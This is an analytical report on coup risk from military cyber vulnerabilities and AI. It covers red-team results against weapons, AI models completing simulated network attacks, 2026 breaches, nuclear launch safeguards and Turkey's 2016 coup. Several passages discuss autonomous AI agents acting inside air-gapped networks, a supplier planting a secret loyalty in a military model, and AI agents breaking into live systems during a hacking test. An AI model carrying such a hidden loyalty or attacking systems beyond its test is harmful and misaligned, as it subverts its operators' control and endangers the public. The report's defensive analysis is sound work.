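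Surveillance falls somewhere in between, because code behind an air gap can collect secrets without help, but the sender can't use them until a person or device carries them out. Outsiders therefore lose most of the advantage that surveillance has on a connected system.

All of this assumes that the sender is outside. Plotters within the army may have accounts on the isolated network, which would let them read its screens and change their orders as events unfold. The useful barriers against them are limits on each account, rules that require two people for dangerous actions, and colleagues who ask questions.

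### An AI agent on the inside

Stuxnet could follow only the instructions it carried, but an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, might adapt to what it found. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks agents that need no remote control could be more useful against air-gapped systems and classified networks. He notes that classified networks have more protections against data leaving than entering.

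The difficulty is that an intruder's agent has to run on whatever computing power it finds, without attracting attention, while defenders can give their own AI as many processors as they can afford. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) takes at least 35 gigabytes, about 70,000 times as much, even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. It would fit on a flash drive, but an ordinary office computer would run it very slowly or not at all. Lohn expects that a weaker agent might perform badly against defenders with better machines, and that a stronger one would be hard to hide.

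Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think defenders would miss more than this suggests. They point to companies that failed to notice the theft of hundreds of gigabytes of data, and argue that an agent could choose to run only on computers with spare processors. But their examples come from networks connected to the internet, where an intruder has many more computers to choose from than on an air-gapped network. As of June 2025, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous military cyber agent. AI systems have since become much better at hacking, but an agent would still need to find enough processors to run on.

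Armies may themselves supply the processors that an intruder's AI agent needs. The Pentagon has already run Claude on classified systems, and military planning software increasingly depends on AI. An intruder's agent might run on any server installed for this work. Lohn warns that AI systems are easy to manipulate and sometimes easy to take over, so an attacker might not need to bring an agent at all. A supplier who had trained a secret loyalty into a model would have a greater advantage, because the army would carry the model across the air gap, run it on powerful computers and ask it for advice.

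Such an agent would weaken the protection that an air gap gives by cutting malware off from its operators. On a command network, it could read reports from the field and respond to them, which Stuxnet could not have done. But the plotters, still outside the gap, could not tell it that the plan had changed or stop it if it misunderstood them, so they would have to trust it with decisions on which their own survival depended.

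### How isolated military equipment is today

By the strict definition, many classified networks have no air gap. SIPRNet links bases around the world, and its encrypted traffic can share cables with other networks. Gateways pass approved data between levels of secrecy. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies send classified data over ordinary networks, including Wi-Fi, inside two layers of encryption. These arrangements can be very secure, but unlike a machine with no connection, they depend on the encryption and the gateways working.

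Some classified work has also moved to computers run by private companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud services at every level from unclassified to top secret. The secret and top-secret clouds are separate from the public internet, and staff with security clearances maintain them. These measures keep outsiders out, but using commercial clouds gives suppliers a larger role in classified systems.

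Remote maintenance can give access to people whom the customer never meant to admit. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding sensitive but unclassified data. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft ended the practice for Pentagon customers within days of the report. Some remote repairs need no connection to the equipment. The Associated Press has described American soldiers in Poland talking Ukrainian crews through howitzer repairs over encrypted chats.

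Weapons are harder to assess. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the GAO warned that even air-gapped weapons could be open to attack through USB devices and compact discs, and that a weapon with no internet connection may be linked to a system that has one. New software also arrives more often. In March 2025 Hegseth made a faster purchasing route the default for weapons software, and programmes on that route must deliver improvements at least once a year. As with NGC2, more frequent updates allow quicker repairs but give harmful code more chances to get in.

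The rules on removable drives have not always been followed either. In December 2018, ten years after the ban, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on five sites that kept technical information about missile defence. Some did not properly protect or monitor classified data on removable drives, and the inspector general also found a classified network without tools to detect intruders. The inspector general blacked out which sites had which problems.

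The Pentagon publishes no list of isolated weapons, and the GAO did not name the weapons it examined in 2018. The contracts and policies suggest that command networks are becoming more connected and that outside companies are more involved in them. But they give little information about how well the remaining barriers work, or about the most closely guarded systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons.

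Lohn points out that onboard AI could also let a device work with fewer connections, or none. A drone that navigates without a datalink gives an outsider less to attack during the flight. But somebody still has to load its software and mission before take-off, and a disloyal supplier or technician could tamper with either.

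## Hacking tests of weapons and of AI systems

A red team is a group that a system's owner hires to attack it as an enemy would. The Pentagon's red teams have usually broken into the weapons they tested, and in 2026 AI models began to complete long simulated attacks without human help. Good AI may therefore make it easier for plotters to break into an army's computers. To stage a coup, they would also have to control the weapons, and the tests provide much less evidence about whether they could.

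### What the Pentagon's red teams reached

GAO's 2018 review of weapon cybersecurity draws on reports of tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly every major weapon programme that reached operational testing in those years had weaknesses serious enough to stop the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Several test teams copied, changed or deleted data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

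One team took over the operators' terminals. It could see their screens live, interfere with the system and watch how they coped. Another team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

The operators often did not notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately conspicuous. When testers briefly shut down one system, its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed anyway. Another system detected the intruders, but its warning indicator was always red, so the staff had stopped paying attention to it. Some operators could not get rid of the testers even after learning about them. One crew tried to block the testers, who easily got round the block, and another needed outside help to restore its system.

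These results are alarming, but control of a "weapon system" may not mean control of something that fires. GAO uses the term for radios and satellites as well as aircraft and ships, and notes that some weapon systems consist entirely of information technology. It does not name the systems tested or describe any case in which a red team aimed or fired anything. The tests are good evidence that intruders could watch and block military systems. They also suggest that intruders could mislead operators by changing what appears on their screens, as with the false map of a loyal battalion.

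The weapons were still in development, so their makers had time to fix them before troops received them, but they did not always do so. In one case, the makers had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the red team used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said that they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being implemented.

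### What a red team has that an outsider lacks

Some of the officials in charge of these weapons thought the tests were unrealistic. They pointed out that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, including details of a system's design. An outsider would have to steal the design or work it out, which was a large part of the effort behind Stuxnet. Testers also have the owner's permission, so they don't risk arrest or a missile strike.

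The test organisations and the NSA rejected the complaint. They said a real enemy can spend months or years on one target, whereas most tests last from a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours. The extra information partly makes up for the shorter time. Red teams also work under rules that an enemy would ignore. GAO mentions a team that could not attack a contractor's company network, another that could not use classified networks, and a test that had to stop because of safety concerns.

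The officials' objection is strong if the plotter is a foreign hacker or a small company with no knowledge of the weapon, but the tests are fairly realistic for officers who already have the manuals and accounts and work in the right building. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote outsiders but not insiders or people who could get physically close to it, such as visitors touring a warship. Lohn notes that insiders' access lets them do serious damage with little technical skill.

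A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time a team needs to break in is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy can take longer. Plotters could also prepare for months, so it would matter little whether the first break-in took an hour or a week. They would need to know how long they could keep control after their first visible order, and the tests provide little evidence about that. If operators had noticed nothing, the testers told them about the attack to see how they would respond. But those operators were dealing with a faulty computer in an exercise, so they had no reason to run to the hangar and disconnect the battery.

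### Newer tests and fewer testers

Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses whether 12 systems could survive enemy attack. It found that six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

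DOT&E's survivability figures don't establish that American weapons have become harder to hack. It judged half of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132, or 30 percent, over the previous nine years. But if the true rate were still 30 percent, a group of 12 would do at least this well about one time in eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and the judgement covers missiles and bullets as well as hacking.

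The public report gives few details about individual weapons. The Air Force finished two tests of its KC-46A tanker against simulated hackers in December 2024, but the report gives no results. Findings on the F-22 fighter's Link 16, a radio network for sharing data, are in a classified document. The missing details make it hard for outsiders to judge the danger, but also keep them from learning which weapon to attack.

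Earlier results were mixed. DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio seriously disrupted missions in exercises in the 2023 fiscal year. A weapon with no internet connection may still have a radio receiver, so isolation from the internet would not protect it against all such attacks. But DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which summarises 49 assessments from the 2022 fiscal year, concludes that even partial use of "zero trust" can help protect important missions if experienced staff run it. A zero-trust network keeps checking users and devices after they have logged in, which limits how far an intruder can move with a stolen account.

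Attacks through suppliers remain difficult to test. DOT&E now recommends cyber assessments of the places where contractors write military software, and of the supply chains behind it. It also reports that its recent work was limited in part because some networks were off limits to testers. Its red teams need more people and more expertise in cloud systems, radio links and AI, which NGC2 and the new drones depend on.

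The office has shrunk since Hegseth ordered cuts to it in May 2025, when it was overseeing 173 weapon programmes. GAO later found that 90 of them had come off the oversight list, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office's own report still counts 173 programmes at the end of September 2025. Neither source explains the discrepancy, which might be due to new additions or a different way of counting.

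The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, often outside their own fields. GAO concluded that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened. With fewer tests, an attacker is more likely to find a flaw in a weapon before its owner does.

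Tests have also revealed little about the people who would have to remove an intruder. Cyber Command is building a shared set of tools for its own operations, the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, but DOT&E had too little data to say whether these tools would keep working under attack.

### AI models on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated company network to measure how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first look at the network to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

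Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out this far ahead almost one time in five. It matters more that a model finished at all, because a plotter who once needed a team of skilled hackers might need only access to the model and enough computing power.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the model could fail and try again. A model that succeeds three times in ten has about an 83 percent chance of getting in at least once in five tries. If its first failure alerts the owner and ends the attack, the chance remains 30 percent. Against real defences, the chance is probably somewhere in between, since the operators GAO described missed many intrusions that their own logs had recorded.

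An office network also differs from a weapon in that it mostly runs common software, which an AI model can learn a lot about from public text. Weapons contain commercial software too, but also special-purpose computers and code that few people outside the manufacturer have seen. Finishing AISI's test shows that a model can carry out a long plan on an ordinary network, but it is weaker evidence that the model could operate a missile launcher.

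In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 version reserved that level for models that could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal. The rating concerns better-defended targets than those on AISI's range. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and a company may choose the higher rating as a precaution.

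### Breaches of live systems in 2026

AI agents have also reached ordinary systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents also reached a live portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans.

A breach of an unclassified computer system used by American spy agencies became public in late November. The *New York Times* reported that it affected the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Associated Press, CNN and the *Washington Post* also reported it, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). The agencies used the system to analyse websites, commercial data and other open sources, so it needed a connection to the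 outside world. An ODNI official said the breach had not disrupted classified systems, and a source told the Associated Press that it had exposed no classified information.

No one has publicly claimed responsibility for the breach or been publicly blamed for it. IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* reports that, according to the Associated Press's source, the authorities had not identified who was responsible. Officials believe that the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released in July to help organisations defend themselves. This does little to identify the hackers, because anyone could obtain the tool and criminals had already adapted it. The reports also do not establish whether the hackers copied anything, or whether they breached several agencies separately or a single system that the agencies shared.

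The breach is evidence that hackers with AI can get into a connected government system. By the officials' account, it is also evidence that keeping secret networks separate still works. The system would have given a plotter little information about the government's plans and no access to weapons.

Around the same time, the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives and stolen property that police use nationwide. An intruder who could add entries might get officers to stop an opponent's car by listing it as stolen, much as with a false entry on a Flock hot list. But no published report describes any change to the records.

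### From a break-in to a weapon that obeys

If an AI agent gets plotters into an army's ordinary network, it may still have to find a way into a separate network that the weapon is on. It then has to understand equipment whose design is secret and send commands that the equipment accepts as its owner's. With a Reaper, the agent would need the codes that protect the datalink, and people would still have to fuel and arm the aircraft. AI could help with the first steps by reading stolen manuals or looking for mistakes in the software.

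The plotters would also have to repeat this for enough weapons to matter. Suppose they need ten systems and have a 60 percent chance of capturing each, the newer Mythos model's success rate on an undefended network. If the systems have nothing in common, the chance of capturing all ten is about 0.6 percent. It could be close to 60 percent if all ten run the same software, because a single flaw might give access to all of them. Both chances would be lower in practice because real networks have defenders, but the gap between them explains why Forethought worries about a single AI project designing most of an army's equipment.

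Plotters may be fairly safe from detection until they first give an order to a weapon. Many of GAO's red teams stayed hidden, and an agent that only copies documents or waits gives operators little reason to suspect an intrusion. But an aircraft that takes off without permission is hard to mistake for a software fault, and the owner can then stop the weapon by force without first finding the malicious code.

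Switching off a captured weapon is less satisfactory when it belongs to a loyal unit that needs it. Shutting down a captured air-defence battery stops the plotters from using it but also leaves the capital without it, which may be all the plotters wanted. They could achieve the same effect by bluffing, if a few convincing signs of an intrusion persuaded commanders to shut down weapons that nobody had captured.

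### How quickly each side can use what AI finds

The strongest argument that attackers have the advantage is that repairs are slow. An AI model can find the same flaw for either side, but an attacker can use it at once, while the owner has to write a repair, test it and install it. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install repairs within 21 days of release, but that fully testing one could take months. Weapons need more careful testing than email servers because a bad repair could make an aircraft crash. Some weapons can receive new software only when they return to a particular base. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast but testing takes as long as before, the number of known, unrepaired flaws will grow.

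Repairs can also interrupt the work they are meant to protect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November 2026, when explaining a series of outages, that institutions were taking systems offline to repair weaknesses and replace old technology. He denied that the outages were a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Those officials discussed included a nationwide halt to flights and a temporary problem on an internal NSA network. According to IBTimes UK, no public evidence links them to the breach at the spy agencies. A ministry can perhaps accept such interruptions, but an air-defence unit on alert would have to leave a gap in its coverage or keep running with a known flaw.

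Defenders don't have to wait for every flaw to be repaired. In several of GAO's cases, the system had already produced a warning or log entry that nobody read. An AI system can read every log continuously without getting used to a red indicator, and this requires no change to the software inside a weapon. It would still raise false alarms, but it might sort them well enough for a small staff to check the rest. Defenders can also give their models the source code and designs, which an outside attacker lacks, and disconnect equipment they don't trust.

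They also have far more people. GAO (2025) counted about 61,000 military and civilian staff in the Pentagon's cyber organisations, plus more than 9,500 contractors. These totals include people who attack other countries' networks or keep the Pentagon's own running. A few plotters with thousands of AI agents might match that headcount, but they could not match the staff's ability to walk into a server room, telephone a base commander or ask the manufacturer for help.

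Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, then asked how AI would change each. He concluded that AI would strengthen some advantages on each side, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so no single answer covers the whole field. He calls these assessments preliminary, and published them in April 2025, before any model had finished AISI's simulated attack. He also notes that Russia made only limited use of cyberattacks in its invasion of Ukraine and preferred conventional weapons, which gives some support to the view that hacking achieves less in war than people had expected.

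In a coup, slow repairs and unread logs would help plotters during the months of preparation, when they want to watch the government and get ready to block its forces. The defenders' numbers and physical access would matter most once the plotters try to direct the systems they have broken into. AI that reads logs could give defenders some advantage during the preparation too, and it may be the cheapest protection in these tests. It would work less well against an officer whose use of the network looks like part of his ordinary job.

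### Who gets the strongest models first

Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos before comparable models spread, and OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Such a head start helps only defenders who can repair their systems in time. If comparable models spread after six months, a bank that installs repairs within three weeks would be ready, but a warship that gets new software once a year could still be vulnerable.

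Defenders' head start may also be short. Artex came out in July as a defensive tool, and by November officials suspected hackers of using it against the CIA. A company can refuse requests that look dangerous, but finding flaws in one's own network takes much the same skills as finding them in somebody else's. Restricting access can separate defenders from attackers only if the company knows who its customers are and which networks they own.

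They also assume that the people with early access are on the defenders' side. That is reasonable for attacks by foreign hackers or criminals, but in a coup, the plotters might work for the AI company, Cyber Command or the president, all of whom could have the strongest model before anyone else. Plotters in the military could also have designs that outside hackers lack, an account on the right network and an official reason to look for flaws. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by giving several independent teams the same model and making each team report the flaws it finds to the others. A plotter could then keep a flaw secret only if every other team had missed it.

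## Nuclear weapons and the locks against unauthorised use

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest part of a state's armed force to take over. Their designers assumed that a thief, a rebellious unit or a disturbed soldier might get hold of one, and tried to make sure that whoever did could not fire it. Most of the safeguards check that an order is genuine. In the United States, a genuine order requires only the president's decision.

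### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must detonate whenever the president properly orders it, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, part of a 2020 Department of Defense handbook. The two requirements conflict. For example, a bomb kept in pieces in a vault is safe from a rogue crew, but it can't be used in time if enemy missiles are half an hour away.

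The Pentagon requires that the chance of a premature detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. A similar figure for deliberate misuse would mean little, because someone trying to defeat a lock does not act at random. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, also estimates how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry out every step of it (Hayes, 2026, *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*).

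Requiring more people to cooperate in a launch makes unauthorised use less likely, but it also makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose one officer in a hundred would join a plot, and one in fifty would fail to carry out a proper order because of illness, error or doubt. If a launch takes four officers, the chance that all four would join is one in a hundred million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 8 percent. The first figure understates the risk because plotters choose their partners.

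### Locks for weapons based abroad

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on aircraft that allied pilots flew. Visitors from Congress's atomic energy committee found such aircraft on a runway, loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

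The lock was the permissive action link, a device that prevents a weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for it in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It could stop a disturbed individual, meet the legal and political need for American control, prevent American or allied troops from firing without permission in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

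Wiesner thought the available locks could not fully achieve that last aim, protection against commandeering. Full protection would also require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy still chose the broadest of five options, which covered weapons for American as well as allied forces, including those in Britain. Wiesner estimated a cost of about $23 million, with installation complete by August 1964.

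Wiesner did not expect the locks to make the weapons themselves less reliable. But a locked weapon would be unusable if headquarters could not get the unlocking number through. Commanders could avoid this by giving the number to the officer guarding the weapon, which would make it as ready for use as before but remove much of the protection the lock had added.

The Air Force may have done something similar at home. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit locks to Minuteman, its land-based long-range missile, until it had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that once the missiles had locks, the Air Force kept the code at eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

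Some modern weapons damage their own critical parts when they sense tampering, which partly meets Wiesner's fourth aim. The Department of Defense's *NUCLEAR WEAPON USE CONTROL* (1996) claims only that use controls "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A delay gives guards time to retake the weapon, which they are ordered to do immediately and by any means necessary.

A delay is especially valuable against a coup. During the coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is thought to store about 50 bombs, and afterwards arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs. Plotters who had to take power overnight could not have waited for specialists to get past the locks, but a government that kept the bombs for months might eventually have extracted their nuclear material.

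### Crews, codes and floppy disks

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must be screened for reliability and able to recognise a wrong action by the other. A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about possible ways to defeat the safeguards, from any two-person team that can reach a weapon. A traitor with that information would therefore need an accomplice who can reach one.

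The order to fire travels as an emergency action message, a short coded message that crews authenticate before they act. Missile and submarine crews need a code from outside to launch, and bomber crews need one to arm their weapons. On land, two officers in an underground control centre have to act together, and officers in a second centre normally have to agree. An unauthorised missile launch would therefore require both the code and control of a missile.

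Missiles on submarines are harder to lock because the submarines stay hidden and may be out of contact. For most of the Cold War, American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without an outside code, and the main safeguard was the number of people on board who had to cooperate. The Navy added a code requirement in the 1990s.

In 2007 the BBC reported that officers on a British submarine needed no code from London to launch, and that the Royal Navy had resisted code locks in the 1960s because they implied that senior officers might disobey orders. Requiring a code would also create a practical problem, because Britain usually has one armed submarine on patrol and a single attack on London could kill everyone able to send the code. Each prime minister instead leaves a sealed letter on board with instructions for that case. This arrangement puts the ability to launch when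 authorised ahead of protection against unauthorised launch, and it means a few officers conspiring together could in principle launch without authorisation, which an American crew cannot do.

Old equipment provided another barrier. Until 2019, part of the American system for sending nuclear orders ran on computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks. An outsider could not reach them over the internet, and few people knew how to program them, which also made them hard to repair.

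### An order that needs no second consent

All these safeguards assume that the person at the top should be obeyed. According to the Congressional Research Service, an American president can ask for advice but does not need the agreement of his generals or Congress to order a nuclear launch, and neither can overrule him. Officers confirm his identity using codes from a card he carries, then pass on the order without voting on whether it is justified. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

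Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to refusal. Training also discourages doubt. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was learning to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

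Senior officials have sometimes improvised a check on the president. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in 1974, reportedly told commanders to consult him or the secretary of state before carrying out any unusual order from President Nixon. In April 2026, a former CIA officer claimed that a general had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House denied the claim and nobody has corroborated it, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* A general who did this would have been acting outside the launch procedure, which gives generals no veto.

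Formal authority can also change hands in a coup. In August 1991, plotters who included the Soviet defence minister confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to the briefcase for approving a nuclear launch. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had their own briefcases, so the plotters may have controlled the arsenal for about three days without having to bypass any locks. This did little to help them, because nuclear weapons could have deterred foreign intervention but were no use for clearing a crowd from the parliament building. The coup collapsed when the troops in Moscow refused to clear the crowd.

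### Proposals for a second consent

Congress has passed none of the several bills before it that would limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require other officials to certify some orders. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) argues for congressional authorisation or, as a second choice, consultation with congressional leaders, with exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack. It also argues that officers' refusals may not be a reliable check on a president who can replace them.

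Opponents mainly object that requiring a second consent would take too long. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Supporters of the bills accept that the president could not consult Congress in that time. But the objection has little force against a rule that covers only a first strike in an otherwise non-nuclear war, because the president might then have days to decide.

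This objection has more force against the wording of the 2025 bill, which Sirota quotes in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*. A strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Read literally, this would stop the president from responding to missiles still in flight. Some supporters would welcome that, because false alarms have occurred. Others fear that an enemy might hope to destroy American missiles before they could leave their silos.

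Opponents can also argue that the president's authority comes from his constitutional role as commander-in-chief, so a court might strike down a law that restricts it. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) points out that the authority also rests on ordinary statutes, which Congress can amend. Sirota thinks such a law would help even if a president ignored it, because an officer could refuse an order that came without proof of authorisation. An officer can more easily see whether Congress has declared war than judge in minutes whether an attack is proportionate.

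### New networks and promises of human control

The United States is replacing much of the old command equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the nuclear command system consists of perhaps 250 separate systems, including radars, satellites and aircraft, and will cost an estimated $154 billion to run and modernise from 2025 to 2034. Officials have discussed linking it more closely with conventional command systems and using commercial technology. That could give suppliers a larger role, as it has in NGC2.

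Congress has responded by requiring yearly assessments of how well the system would withstand a cyberattack. It also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of anything, including hacking, that could lead to unauthorised use. Forging a launch order would still be extremely difficult. Deceiving the president might be easier, since he has only minutes to judge the sensor data. In November 1979, a training program on a warning computer falsely showed a massive Soviet attack, which officers dismissed after checking satellites and radars directly. The warning system still compares two kinds of sensor, so an intruder would have to falsify both consistently.

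Governments have concentrated on keeping AI from making the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping of China endorsed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, and an American law passed the next month says that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action to carry out a nuclear order. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in all major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it.

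The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). No nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which relays a Hong Kong newspaper's report.

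Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the term for different degrees of automation. Neither government has endorsed his proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Even a precise definition would restrict only automation. It would not stop a president from ordering a strike alone, because a human would still be in control.

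### Could armed drones have the same locks?

A coded lock on a Reaper's missiles would physically prevent the crew from firing without the officer's approval, so a disloyal crew could fly the drone over the capital but not fire its missiles. Other nuclear safeguards could be adapted in the same way.

| Nuclear safeguard | Possible version for drones and command networks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
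| Coded lock | Missiles stay unarmed until a headquarters outside the unit sends a code | A jammed link leaves the drone harmless |
| Two-person rule | Two people load weapons, change targeting software or issue codes | Gives up some of the staff that automation saves |
| Agreement by separate crews | A second headquarters confirms orders to fire | Delay |
| Parts that disable themselves | A captured drone destroys its own electronics | A false alarm destroys a working weapon |

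The delay matters least for a Reaper on a planned strike, because it may circle for hours before firing and could receive the code on the way. It matters most for air defence, where an interceptor may have only a minute or two to catch a jet-powered drone, and a crew waiting for a code could lose a power station. An army could lock the weapons that attack people on the ground and leave interceptors unlocked at little risk.

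Drones are also harder to lock because there are so many of them. The United States has fewer than 4,000 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, each guarded and carefully recorded, while Ukraine builds millions of small drones a year. Issuing a separate code for each drone would be a huge task, and a code shared by thousands would be worth stealing. Locks make more sense for the few hundred large drones that carry the heaviest weapons.

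Whoever holds the codes can also block the force, as SpaceX could with its approved list. If the head of state holds them all, the lock protects him against rebellious officers but does not stop him from using the drones illegally. To restrain him, the law would have to give part of the code for armed flights over the country's own territory to someone he cannot dismiss, such as a judge or a leader of the legislature. A legitimate government facing a sudden rebellion would then have to find that person before it could use its drones.

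In 2014, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Scientific American* for remote kill switches in heavy conventional weapons after the Islamic State captured American equipment in Iraq. Forethought's off-switch for autonomous weapons is similar. Directive 3000.09 does not require a coded lock or a second consenting officer. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, and Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

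## Turkey's failed coup of 2016 and the refusal of crews

On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. The plotters already had fighter jets, attack helicopters and tanks, with crews who knew how to use them, so they did not have to hack anything. They still lost within about fourteen hours. The attempt shows how much advanced weapons help someone who wants to seize a state, and what can happen when some of the people needed refuse to take part.

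### What the plotters had

The General Staff, the headquarters of the Turkish military, published a count of the rebel forces on 27 July. The table gives those figures as reported by Bianet, a Turkish news site.

| Force | Number |
|---|---|
| People | 8,651, including 1,676 conscripts and 1,214 cadets |
| Planes | 35, including 24 fighter jets |
| Helicopters | 37, including 8 attack helicopters |
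| Armoured vehicles | 246, including 74 tanks |
| Ships | 3 |

The people who took part made up 1.5 percent of the armed forces, and fewer than half of them had a light weapon. The planes used were 7 percent of the military's total, according to Daily Sabah (2016), a pro-government newspaper. Bianet and Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt* both give the number of tanks as 74. Deccan Chronicle's *Turkish military says coup plotting soldiers account for 1.5 per cent*, a Reuters report, gives 37, which may be a slip, since that is also the number of helicopters.

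The General Staff had a reason to make the rebellion look small. Daily Sabah also reports that the authorities detained over 120 generals, about a third of those in service. Either the plot reached much higher in the ranks than one would expect from the number of soldiers, or the government detained generals who had little to do with it. But even 8,651 people are more than the few battalions with which other coups have succeeded, so the size of the force alone does not explain the failure.

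### The night of 15 July

The attempt became public around 10 p.m., according to Esen and Gumuscu (2017). Most of the other times below are approximate and come from Turkish officials, broadcasters and court testimony.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Afternoon | An army pilot warns the intelligence service |
| Early evening | General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the General Staff, bans military flights and orders tanks to stay in barracks |
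| After 9 p.m. | Plotters take Akar hostage |
| 10 p.m. | Soldiers block the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul, and jets fly low over Ankara |
| After 11 p.m. | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım tells television channels by phone that a faction of the army is rebelling |
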